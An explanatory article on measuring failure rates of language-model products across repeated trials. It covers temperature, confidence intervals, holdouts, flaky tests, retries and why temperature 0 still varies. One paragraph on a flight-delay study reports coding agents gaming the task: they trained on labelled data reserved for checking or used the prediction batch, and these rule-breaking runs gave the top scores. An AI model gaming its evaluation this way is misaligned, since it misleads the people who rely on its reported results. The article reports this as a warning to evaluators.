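# Repeated trials, confidence intervals and private holdouts in testing language-model systems before release

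## What is being measured when a system's answers vary?

Companies build language models into products such as customer-service agents, coding assistants and search tools. Before they release a product or a new version of it, they need to know how often it goes wrong. Most ordinary software that passes a test will pass it again unless someone changes the code. But a product built on a language model can handle a request correctly five times and fail on the sixth, even though nobody has changed anything. Testers therefore have to estimate a failure rate from repeated attempts, much as a pollster estimates support for a candidate from a sample of voters.

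The statistical methods for handling this variation are old, but people who test language models use them unevenly. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes evaluation pipelines that often treat models as deterministic functions. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found that many agent benchmarks report one result per agent, without repeated runs or a measure of uncertainty. The vocabulary is also unsettled. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 notice for a draft guide, the US standards agency NIST asked the public which terms the field should standardise.

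### Sampling, temperature and many steps

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so one unlikely draw near the start can lead to a quite different answer.

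Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If z_i is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, the probability of drawing token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's customer-service agent for a refund that the agent must refuse under the shop's policy. Only two tokens have any real chance of opening the reply: "Unfortunately", with a score of 5, and "Certainly", with a score of 2. The reply opens with "Certainly" 4.7% of the time at temperature 1, about 0.25% at temperature 0.5, and 18% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score, which should make the output repeatable, but in practice it often still varies. A low temperature also does not make the answer right, because if "Certainly" had the higher score, temperature 0 would produce the wrong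 opening every time.

An agent is a system in which the model takes actions as well as writing text. The refund agent looks up an order, reads the record, perhaps calls a payment tool, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. Each step involves more sampling. If a task takes ten steps, and each has an independent 2% chance of an unrecoverable error, the task fails with probability 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Real agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, and mistakes at different steps tend to be related, so this calculation only roughly explains why long tasks fail more often than short ones.

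Some of the randomness comes from outside the model. Mustahsan and colleagues list as sources ambiguous task descriptions, tool errors, rate limits, slow responses, rules for retries and timeouts, and loose matching in the scoring. In their experiments, a query that timed out after 120 seconds counted as a wrong answer, so slow responses from a provider could lower an agent's score even if the model had not changed.

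### The system under test

The system that passes or fails a test is the model together with its prompt, tools, settings, surrounding code and serving provider. Testers often call the surrounding code a harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines a harness as the software that controls which tools a model can use, what it remembers between requests and how its context is managed.

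In 2026, the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark showed how much the harness can matter. The benchmark, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of turn-based games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player has to work out by acting. The score takes into account how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline, so it is not a simple pass rate.

ARC Prize tests models through two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the provider designed, such as preserving the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacting long conversations. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter (ARC Prize, *Results*). The same model scored 70.3% on the Standard harness (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The choice of harness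 also changes which model scores higher. Faisal reports 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Standard harness, well above GPT-6.2 Astra, but in ARC Prize's overall table Fable 5.2 has 97.72% and GPT-6.2 Astra has 100%.

Could a gap of 30 points be luck? ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run and not to average across runs, so the two figures come with no estimate of their spread. Results for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, make luck a poor explanation all the same. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published scores for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much reasoning the model does before it acts:

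| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The lowest score with the adapter is 34 points above the highest score without it. Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The 1.3-point difference between "high" and "max" in the adapter column may well be chance. Oddly, the model did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, and it is worth repeating the test before trying to explain that result.

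OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued over the harness in July, when the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* partly blamed a harness that discarded the model's reasoning and cut off old context. OpenAI also said its own setup was closer to how it deploys the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that a standardised approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. That is a good reason for a public leaderboard to use a common interface. For a release decision, OpenAI's argument is stronger, because the relevant failure rate is that of the configuration customers will use. If the shop changes how its refund agent stores earlier messages, it is testing a new system, and the old measurement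 may no longer apply.

### One refund agent, three failure rates

An item is one test question, task or scenario. Suppose the shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. In one item, a customer asks for a refund 41 days after delivery and claims that an employee has already promised it. The order record contains no such promise, so the agent should refuse.

A trial is one attempt by the system at one item, with nothing carried over from earlier attempts. A grader marks the trial as passed or failed. The grader may be a person, a program or another model; Mustahsan and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini judge whether an agent's output matched the reference answer. For the refund agent, a program could check whether the agent called the payment tool, but it would miss a trial in which the agent promised a refund without sending it. A run is one trial of every item in the set.

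The failure rate of an item is the probability that a trial fails. The team can't observe this rate directly and has to estimate it from the number of failures. If the rate is 30% for the customer with the claimed promise, a single trial will still pass 70% of the time. Ten trials will produce three failures on average, but exactly three only about 27% of the time, and any count from one to five would be unremarkable.

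One item is a narrow test, so the team writes 50, all of them requests that the agent should refuse. In five of them the customer claims an earlier promise, and the agent fails each of these 30% of the time. The other 45 are plainer, and it fails each of those 1% of the time. The failure rate for the set is the average over its items:

(5 × 30% + 45 × 1%) / 50 = 3.9%

A typical run would show about two failures.

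The shop, however, cares about the requests that customers will actually send. Suppose that word gets around and 30% of the real out-of-policy requests include a claimed promise, where the test set has 10%. If the test items are otherwise typical of their kinds, the failure rate on real requests is

0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 1% = 9.7%

So one unchanged system has a failure rate of 30% on an item, 3.9% on a set and 9.7% on a population, and all three figures are correct. Benchmark accuracy is expected performance on exactly the items in the set (here 96.1%), and generalized accuracy is expected performance on the wider population that the set represents (here 90.3%). The population also needs a careful definition, because the 9.7% applies only to out-of-policy requests. If these make up one conversation in twenty, the agent wrongly agrees to a refund in about 0.5% of all conversations.

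More trials on the same 50 items would bring the team's estimate closer to 3.9% but no closer to 9.7%. To draw conclusions about the population, the team needs items that represent it. The statistical model that Mustahsan and colleagues use treats tasks as a random sample from a larger pool. For one benchmark, they drew such a sample by picking 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, which tests whether a system can combine information from several documents. They gave most of their agents 64 trials at each question. That design supports conclusions about the 824 questions, but extra trials cannot show whether those questions resemble what the users of a given search product ask. If the refund team invented its 50 items, it has even less basis for generalizing, because the items are not a random sample from any pool.

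### What a confidence interval means

Suppose the team runs the agent 200 times on the item with the claimed promise and counts 60 failures. The estimated failure rate is 30%, and one standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 37%. With 20 trials and six failures, the estimate would also be 30%, but the interval would be wider, from about 15% to 52%.

The 95% describes the procedure that produced the interval. If the team repeated the experiment many times, running 200 new trials and computing a new interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true failure rate. Any one interval either contains it or does not, and the team cannot tell which. Strictly, this does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 24% and 37%. That claim requires a Bayesian method, which starts from an explicit assumption about how plausible each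 rate was before the test. The misreading is very common, but it seldom does much harm when there is plenty of data and little prior knowledge.

A more serious mistake is to expect 95% of future results to fall inside the interval. If the true rate is 30% and a colleague runs 20 trials, the colleague's result will fall outside the range of 24% to 37% nearly half the time by chance alone.

The interval also reflects only the random variation that the experiment sampled through repetition. Two hundred trials on one item give no information about the other 49. Repeated runs over all 50 items can give an interval for the 3.9% rate, but not for the rate among real customers. The interval also doesn't account for systematic errors, such as mistakes in grading. If the grader misses one failure in five, a true failure rate of 30% will look like 24%, and more trials will only narrow the interval around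 24%.

### Development set and holdout

When the team finds failures, it reads the failed conversations, adds a line about unrecorded promises to the prompt, and tests again, repeating this until the failures stop. The items it uses this way form the development set. After several rounds the prompt suits those particular items, down to their wording, and the failure rate on them is no longer a fair estimate of the rate on requests that nobody has tuned for. The team therefore needs a holdout, a group of items that it keeps out of all tuning and uses only for the final measurement. The two groups can come from the same source. But if someone reads the failures on the holdout and then edits the prompt, those items have become development items, even if they are still labelled as a holdout.

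ARC Prize publishes some of its tasks for research and development, ranks leading models on a semi-private set, and reserves a private set for its competition. In its policy, it warns providers not to use its evaluations as an iterative development tool. Keeping tasks private also reduces contamination, which is a model's exposure to test items or their answers.

A system may do much better on the development set than on the holdout because of tuning or because the holdout is harder. In ARC-AGI-3 the public tasks are harder, so ARC Prize expects models to score higher on the semi-private set. The refund team can largely avoid a difference in difficulty by collecting one pool of real requests and splitting it at random before anyone starts work on the prompt.

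## What does a single-run fixture show, and what does it miss?

In ordinary software testing, a fixture is a test case with a fixed input and a fixed expected result. A programmer runs it once and treats a pass as conclusive. For example, a fixture for a function that checks a shop's 30-day refund window might supply a delivery date 41 days ago and expect the answer "no". Programmers collect hundreds of these fixtures and run them after every change, usually automatically through a continuous integration service. This practice, called regression testing, catches changes that break something that used to work.

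Regression tests assume that code is deterministic. As Ziftci and Cavalcanti, of Google, describe the assumption, a test on unchanged code with the same configuration either always passes or always fails. Its failure rate is therefore 0% or 100%, and a single run shows which. The refund agent's failure rate on an item can be anywhere between the two.

### Recorded and live fixtures

Teams that build on language models use two kinds of fixture, recorded responses and mocks. A recorded fixture replays a saved response from the model. The Python library VCR.py does this for web services in general. It saves the response to a file called a cassette and returns the saved copy whenever the code repeats the request, so the test works offline and gives the same result each time. A mock is an artificial response that programmers substitute for the real one. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated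 structural testing of LLM-based agents*, use mocks to hold the model's behaviour fixed while they test an agent's components.

A single-run fixture replays a saved reply, so the model never runs during the test. If the saved reply correctly refuses a refund, the test will pass every time, even if the live model has started granting every refund. The fixture tests the parser and the code around the model, but it does not measure how often the model fails.

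A single-run fixture may also leave much of the surrounding code untested. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, built recordings of six incidents, including one in which an agent took the size of a refund from the order number. The fix was a cap inside the refund tool. When they replayed every step, including the tool's result, the test failed on both the faulty tool and the corrected one, because neither ran. When they replayed the model's first response but ran the tool afresh, the test failed on the faulty tool and passed on the corrected one. They then made 192 altered copies of the corrected tools, each with one small change. Full replay caught none of them, and running the tool caught 51. No test built from these recordings could have caught another 110, because the change made no difference for the one input each recording contained. The benchmark is small and its models are simulated,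 but full replay would miss faults in the tools of any system, because it doesn't run them.

A live fixture sends its input to the real model once and checks the answer, so it samples only one of the model's possible behaviours. Some setups mix live and recorded parts. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), for example, describes a replay mode in which a new model works through an old case using the recorded tool outputs. This removes variation caused by tools and databases, but not variation from the model's own sampling, and each case is still run only once.

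### The arithmetic of one pass

A case that fails 10% of the time passes a single run 90% of the time. To see how little one pass rules out, suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance of a pass is then 1 − p. A one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which a result this good would have only a 5% chance:

1 − p = 0.05, so p = 95%

After a single pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 95%. Ten passes in a row would lower it to about 26%. A single failure can be more informative than a single pass. If the agent must never do something, one failure shows that it does not meet the requirement.

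A common way of checking a fix is unreliable for the same reason. Someone sees the agent accept the false promise, edits the prompt, runs the case again and gets a refusal. But because the agent fails this item 30% of the time, it would refuse 70% of the time even if the edit had no effect.

Combining many live fixtures into a suite creates the opposite problem. Test suites are usually "green" only if every case passes and "red" otherwise. If fifty cases each fail 2% of the time, independently, the probability that all of them pass is

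0.98^50 ≈ 36%

The suite fails in almost two out of three runs even when nothing has changed. If a bad edit then doubles every test's failure rate from 2% to 4%, the suite still passes 13% of the time. The overall result carries some information, but a team that sees the suite fail on most days will soon stop investigating. Counting the failed tests is better than recording only whether the suite passed, though a count from one run is noisy too. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on a coding benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked.

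### Flaky tests and retries

Ordinary software also has some "flaky" tests, which both pass and fail on the same code. In *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, Micco (2016) attributes them to causes such as concurrency, unreliable third-party code and infrastructure problems. About 1.5% of test runs at Google gave a flaky result, and almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. About 84% of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test.

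Developers respond by running the test again. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) studied 1,960 open-source Java projects. A build here is one run of an automated workflow, which often includes tests. Of the 52,610 rerun builds left after excluding reruns caused by an approval rule, 68% were flaky, meaning their outcome changed with no change to the code. Developers tend to rerun the builds they already suspect, so the figure for all builds would be much lower. About 29% of the flaky builds needed more than one rerun before the outcome changed, and a few needed as many as 20.

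Google let engineers mark a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. Micco notes that this reduces false alarms but encourages developers to ignore flakiness until a test starts failing three times in a row. It also delays the discovery of real faults, because a broken 15-minute test takes 45 minutes to report a failure.

The rule is at least understandable when a failure comes from the test machinery, which customers never touch. With a language model, the variation is part of the product. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AgentAssay* that testers should therefore accommodate it instead of trying to suppress it. If the refund agent wrongly sends money on its first attempt, the fact that a second attempt would have gone well doesn't help the shop.

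Retrying until the test turns green changes what the team measures. A case with failure rate p fails three independent attempts in a row with probability p³, so the test report shows p³ where the customer experiences p:

| True failure rate | Passes a single attempt | Passes within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 97.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 48.8% |

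A case that fails half the time usually passes under this rule. The effect on a whole suite is larger. All 50 of the refund team's items pass together in about 11% of runs with one attempt per item, and in about 87% with up to three, although the retries don't make the agent any less likely to give away money.

The bias arises because the team reruns failures but not passes. If the log keeps every attempt, the team can remove the bias by scoring only the first attempts, which are still a fair sample. Selecting among whole runs causes a similar bias. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that reporting only the best run identifies the luckiest draw. Retries belong in the test when the product itself makes them. If the deployed agent checks its draft and tries again before replying, one trial should include that whole loop.

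### Where fixtures earn their place

Fixtures are still worth keeping because much of an agent is ordinary code, and bugs in that code can cause failures that look like the model's fault. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) gives the example of a tool argument that the code parses incorrectly. Recorded fixtures are well suited to catching this kind of bug. They can check that a response matches the required schema (the expected fields and data types), that the code calls the right tool with the right arguments, and that it handles a malformed response without crashing.

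Developers probably have too few of these tests. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the harness code that depends on the model's output in ten widely used open-source agents. On average, the projects' existing tests ran only 44% of that code's lines, from 5% in RD-Agent to 93% in Kimi Code. They caught only about a third of the faults that the researchers planted in that code. The researchers then built a test generator for it, which found 122 real bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted.

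Recorded fixtures are especially useful for rare responses. Suppose the model produces a malformed tool call once in a thousand attempts. A team testing live would need a thousand trials on average to see it, but once someone has saved an example, the team can test the code against it after every change. These tests add almost no time or expense. Chawla and Koul's six tests run in 3.6 milliseconds without calling a real model. A recording goes out of date if a new model version formats its responses differently, so the team has to make new recordings from time to time.

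Live fixtures catch large breakages early. If someone misspells a tool's name and the agent now fails every time, one call will reveal it. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If an edit doubles the refund agent's failure rate on its 50 items from 3.9% to 7.8%, a typical run will go from two failures to four, but the unedited agent already fails four or more times in about one run in ten.

### Tests for variable output

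The simplest alternative is to require a pass rate. Instead of asserting that the output equals an expected value, Bhardwaj requires the probability of an acceptable output to be at least some threshold. The test runs many trials and returns pass, fail or, if there is not yet enough data to decide, inconclusive. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, also call for testing tools that can make assertions about behaviour across repeated runs.

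Checking whether an agent meets a threshold requires enough repeated trials. If the rule is "at least nine passes out of ten", an agent that fails 20% of the time will meet it 38% of the time, and one that fails 5% of the time will fail to meet it 9% of the time. Allowing an inconclusive verdict stops the team from treating a small sample as an answer.

The objection to repeated trials is their cost, which depends mostly on the agent. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 trials per scenario, or 5,000 for a suite of 50 scenarios. At $5 to $15 for a complex agent run on a frontier model, each check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 trials, or about three cents each. At that price, the same check would cost about $150.

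Another approach is to test an invariant, a condition that every acceptable output must satisfy. Because a refusal can be phrased well in many ways, the refund team can require that the agent never calls the payment tool for an out-of-policy order, whatever it writes. But the condition has to be strict enough to catch real failures. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, reports that when language models write such conditions, they often produce trivial ones, such as that a function returns a value of the correct type. The refund agent could satisfy a condition like that while approving every request.

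Property-based testing checks whether a condition, called a property, holds for many generated inputs. According to *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the tester needs a property, a generator of valid inputs, and an oracle, which determines whether a result is correct. For the refund agent, the generator could vary the product, the delivery date, and the customer's tone and excuse. In deterministic code, an input that breaks the property will break it again, so one trial per input is enough. With a live model, one trial on each of 200 generated requests can still estimate the average failure rate across the requests the generator produces. But one trial can't show whether a particular failed request is unusually hard or failed by chance, so the team has to repeat that request to find out.

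Sometimes the team can avoid repeated trials by moving the rule into code. If the payment tool rejects any refund after 30 days, ordinary fixtures can test that rejection because the model's randomness doesn't affect it. The agent might still promise a refund that the tool won't send, so the team would need live trials to measure how often that happens.

Metamorphic testing compares a system's outputs for related inputs. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces the method to a 1998 proposal by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. The tester may not know the right answer for either input, but knows how the answers should relate. For example, rewording a refund request without changing its facts should not change the decision. Testers can use one such relation to generate a very large number of tests without anyone labelling the answers.

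For a random system, though, a single comparison can mislead. Suppose the agent fails 30% of the time on both wordings, so the wording has no effect. The two decisions will still differ with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. Both will be wrong 9% of the time, and the test will then pass because they agree. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, therefore recommends running the same group of related inputs repeatedly and comparing the distributions of outputs. For the refund agent, that means comparing the failure rates on the two wordings.

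Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how consistently failed tests fail again. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, then reran each of the 99,099 failures nine times. Only 28% failed all ten runs, while 62% failed at least six. Cho and colleagues conclude that flakiness is not a major concern. That seems too generous, since the other 38% failed in five runs or fewer, and nobody reran the tests that had passed. Repetition would not remove every false alarm either. When the researchers inspected a sample of failures by hand, only 62% were real faults, and the most common problem was a rewording that changed the meaning too much or too little.

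Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, applied the method to file formats in 48,000 executions. They gave four document-processing systems the same content in four formats, and decisions differed across formats in 41% of cases on average. In the worst cases, changing the format cut accuracy by more than 50%, which is hard to put down to chance. But they also repeated executions with the format unchanged, a check that is impossible with a single run, and found inconsistent decisions in 45% of cases on average. Some of the disagreement between formats may therefore be run-to-run variation.

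## How much do identical runs differ, and why?

Bjarnason and colleagues found their range of 2.2 to 6.0 points in 60,000 attempts at coding tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In each of its 500 tasks, an agent has to fix a problem reported in a software project, and automated tests check the fix. The researchers combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations on the full set ten times. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness at temperature 0 solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best, so someone who ran it only once could have reported either figure.

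The standard deviation describes how far a run typically lands from the average. Across the 12 combinations it was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. It is better than the range for comparing studies, because the range grows with the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, ten runs will span about 4.6 points on average, but three runs only about 2.5. At that standard deviation, two runs of an unchanged agent will differ by two points or more about a third of the time, so a gain of that size is weak evidence of progress if each version was run only once.

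*CausalOdyssey* (2026) reports this kind of variation in a system that ranks possible rare diseases for a patient. The developers removed some of the system's agents one at a time and reran the test on 624 patients. These agents act only after the ranking, so removing them could not affect the score. The score still changed by up to 2.4 points because, as the developers recognised, each rerun sampled a new ranking. If the agents had acted earlier, the same change would have looked like evidence that one of them was doing harm.

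### One job, 584 runs

A benchmark score averages over many tasks, but a team often wants to know how well an agent will do one particular job. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents do a single job 584 times. The job was to improve a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. Each agent received 100,000 flights from 2005 for training and 100,000 labelled flights from 2006 for checking its progress. The researchers scored each delivered program on a million 2006 flights that no agent had seen. The score was AUC, the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the starting program scored 0.7148.

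In the main part of the study, the researchers ran each of the six pairings of three harnesses and two models 52 times. Every run that kept to the rules improved on the starting program. The average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, which is less than the typical standard deviation within one pairing, 0.0107. Very little of that spread within pairings came from the scoring, which had an error of about 0.0005. The rest came from what the agents did and from any changes in the hosted model services, which the researchers couldn't freeze.

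When the researchers compared two harnesses on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the harness with the lower long-run average scored higher 28 to 44% of the time. These comparisons were hard because the averages differed by at most 0.0053, and choosing the wrong harness when the difference is that small does little harm. The researchers found a larger difference in another 156 runs, where replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average score by 0.0091 and the list-price cost about fifteenfold. The gain was seven times its standard error, so it was very unlikely to be chance, but a comparison of one run each would favour the smaller model 28% of the time.

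In ten of the 312 runs in the main part, the agent broke the rules by training on the labelled 2006 flights, which it could use only for checking, or by computing features from the batch of flights it had to predict. Those ten runs include the seven highest scores, up to 0.8293, while the best run that kept to the rules scored 0.7695. The more runs a team makes, the more likely it is that the top-scoring program broke the rules. Repeating the job helps if the team rejects those programs first, as the best of three attempts typically scored 0.0081 above a single attempt.

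The researchers also retrained the delivered programs and tested them on a million flights from 2007:

| | 2006 flights | 2007 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the starting program | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
| Typical standard deviation within a pairing | 0.0107 | 0.0060 |
| Largest difference between pairing averages | 0.0095 | 0.0021 |
| Gain from the larger model | 0.0091 | 0.0027 |
| Rule-abiding runs worse than the starting program | 0 of 446 | 33 of 446 |

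Two thirds of the gain disappeared. The starting program did slightly better on the later year (0.7175), so a harder year does not explain the loss. The agents had tuned their programs to 2006, and more runs could not have revealed this, since every run used flights from the same year. These effect sizes come from one dataset and one kind of job, but a team that repeats its own test a hundred times on last year's requests would miss the same problem.

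### Why some scores hardly move

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) report small run-to-run variation in *MM-ToolSandBox*, which tests agents that work from photos and screenshots, with 511 tools and a simulated user, on 258 scenarios. They repeated the whole test three times for two models and found standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points, close to the figures from SWE-bench Verified. This variation is small compared with the range of success rates across models, from 11.6% to 48.8%. But another run could easily reverse the order of the top two, Claude 4.5 Opus at 48.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 48.1%.

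Three runs are also too few to measure a standard deviation well. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to six times it. For Kimi 2.6, grading the same recorded conversations three times gave a standard deviation of 0.79, while repeating everything, including the grading, gave 0.70. Grading alone almost certainly showed more variation only by chance, because there were so few runs.

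Some scores really are steadier than others, and a formula shows why. Suppose a set has N items, item i fails with probability p_i, and the trials are independent. The standard deviation of the score from one run to the next is

SD = √( Σ p_i (1 − p_i) ) / N

An item adds the most to the variance of the score (the square of the standard deviation) when it fails half the time, and nothing when it always passes or always fails. On the refund team's 50 items, the standard deviation is 2.4 points. The five items with a claimed promise are a tenth of the set but account for 70% of the variance.

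A large set therefore gives a steadier score. *MemCode* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, reports six runs of 1,540 questions at temperature 0, and the results stayed within 0.84 points, or 13 questions. A score is also steadier if most items are either easy or far too hard for the system. In *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, 86.6% of the combinations of model and task gave the same result in every run. Most of the variation came from eight tasks that depend on timing, such as downloading a file before its link expires.

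How much identical runs differ also depends on the model. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) ran a set of database tasks three times with each of three models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93% of tasks passed every time or failed every time, compared with 78 to 79% for DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o. These percentages overstate how many tasks always give the same result, because a task that fails 10% of the time still has a 73% chance of passing three times in a row.

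Results on individual tasks can also vary between runs even when the average barely changes. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one configuration five times, and its quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100. Yet of the 32 test scenarios, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. The index stayed steady partly because it combines several measures and partly because good and bad luck on different scenarios cancelled out. A customer who makes a single request doesn't benefit from this averaging. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but it solved only 15.5% of tasks in all five attempts (a measure called pass^5).

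### Why temperature 0 still varies

Setting the temperature to 0 removes sampling, the most obvious cause of variation, but a good deal of variation remains. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0, against 0.7 to 1.5 at the temperatures that the models' developers recommend. None of the six pairs of model and harness varied less at temperature 0. This does not prove that temperature 0 makes agents less steady, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs can easily be off by a quarter.

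The remaining variation starts with arithmetic. Computers store most of the numbers inside a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. As a result, the order of addition can change the total. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

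In the upper line, the computer rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice, so the total stays at 1,000. In the lower line, it adds the fours together first, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010, the nearest number with three significant digits. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a model adds a vast number of terms for each token.

So why would the order change between two identical requests? In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced it to the way servers share work. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch. The programs that do the arithmetic on its graphics chips, called kernels, split long sums into parts so that many processor cores can work at once, and the best way to split them depends on the size of the batch. The chain of events runs as follows:

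1. More or fewer people use the service, so the size of the batch changes.
2. The kernels split and order the sums differently.
3. The scores of the possible next tokens change very slightly.
4. If two tokens have almost the same score, the other one may now come out on top.
5. The model continues from that token, and the rest of the text changes with it.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the differences between identical language-model runs to varying batch sizes, rather than to parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. A server would produce exactly the same output if it received exactly the same batch again, but no user controls what everyone else sends. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of nondeterminism.

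Identical runs can also differ for reasons other than batch size. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) sent a prompt with no other requests in the batch and still got different texts on repeated runs. The variation stopped when they switched off one software routine for computing attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. In one case, a token's score had changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead.

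To see how much outputs can vary at temperature 0, Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in naming Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 texts were identical. But the deterministic software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it took 55 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts, or 42 after some improvement, while the standard software took 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that if just one of 11 requests in a batch needed a deterministic answer, the server's output for all of them fell by 56%.

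The slowdown from deterministic serving has since shrunk. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the deterministic modes of two popular serving engines took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own method, which keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from influencing the choice among them, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. These methods require control of the server, so a team that rents a model through a provider's interface benefits from them only if the provider uses them.

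### Tools, time limits and simulated users

An agent's tools and time limits add variation that no kernel can remove. *ARIA* (2026), which describes a system that uses a language model to test the software in car displays, repeated six scenarios five times each. Within each scenario, all the runs that reached a verdict reached the same one. The variation came mostly from runs that hit a limit on retries or steps and stopped without a verdict. If the deployed product has the same limits, the team should count such runs as failures rather than discard them as technical errors, because the product's users will get no answer either.

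Tests of conversational agents often use a second language model to play the user, and its output varies too. Ma and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and started it afresh for every repeat. Some of this variation is welcome, because real customers also phrase the same request in different ways. But the simulated user can also play its part wrongly. A human annotator who read 100 of the conversations judged that it had done so in ten. If a simulated customer forgets to mention the promised refund, the refund agent faces an easier item than the team intended, and a pass is weak evidence that it could handle the intended one.

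### How one token changes the outcome

Once two runs differ by one token, each continues from a different text. If the model is running as an agent, the difference soon affects its actions too. A different search command returns different files, and the agent reasons from those. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token and found that they generally diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview in the researchers' own simple harness, half of the pairs had diverged by the fifth token at temperature 1 and by the 56th at temperature 0.

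In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class called Paginator in the web framework Django. Two runs at temperature 0 had the same first 93 tokens. Then the model planned to "search for" the class in the first run and to "check" the source code in the second. In the first run, it guessed which file it needed and looked only there. It found the right file but put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second run, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

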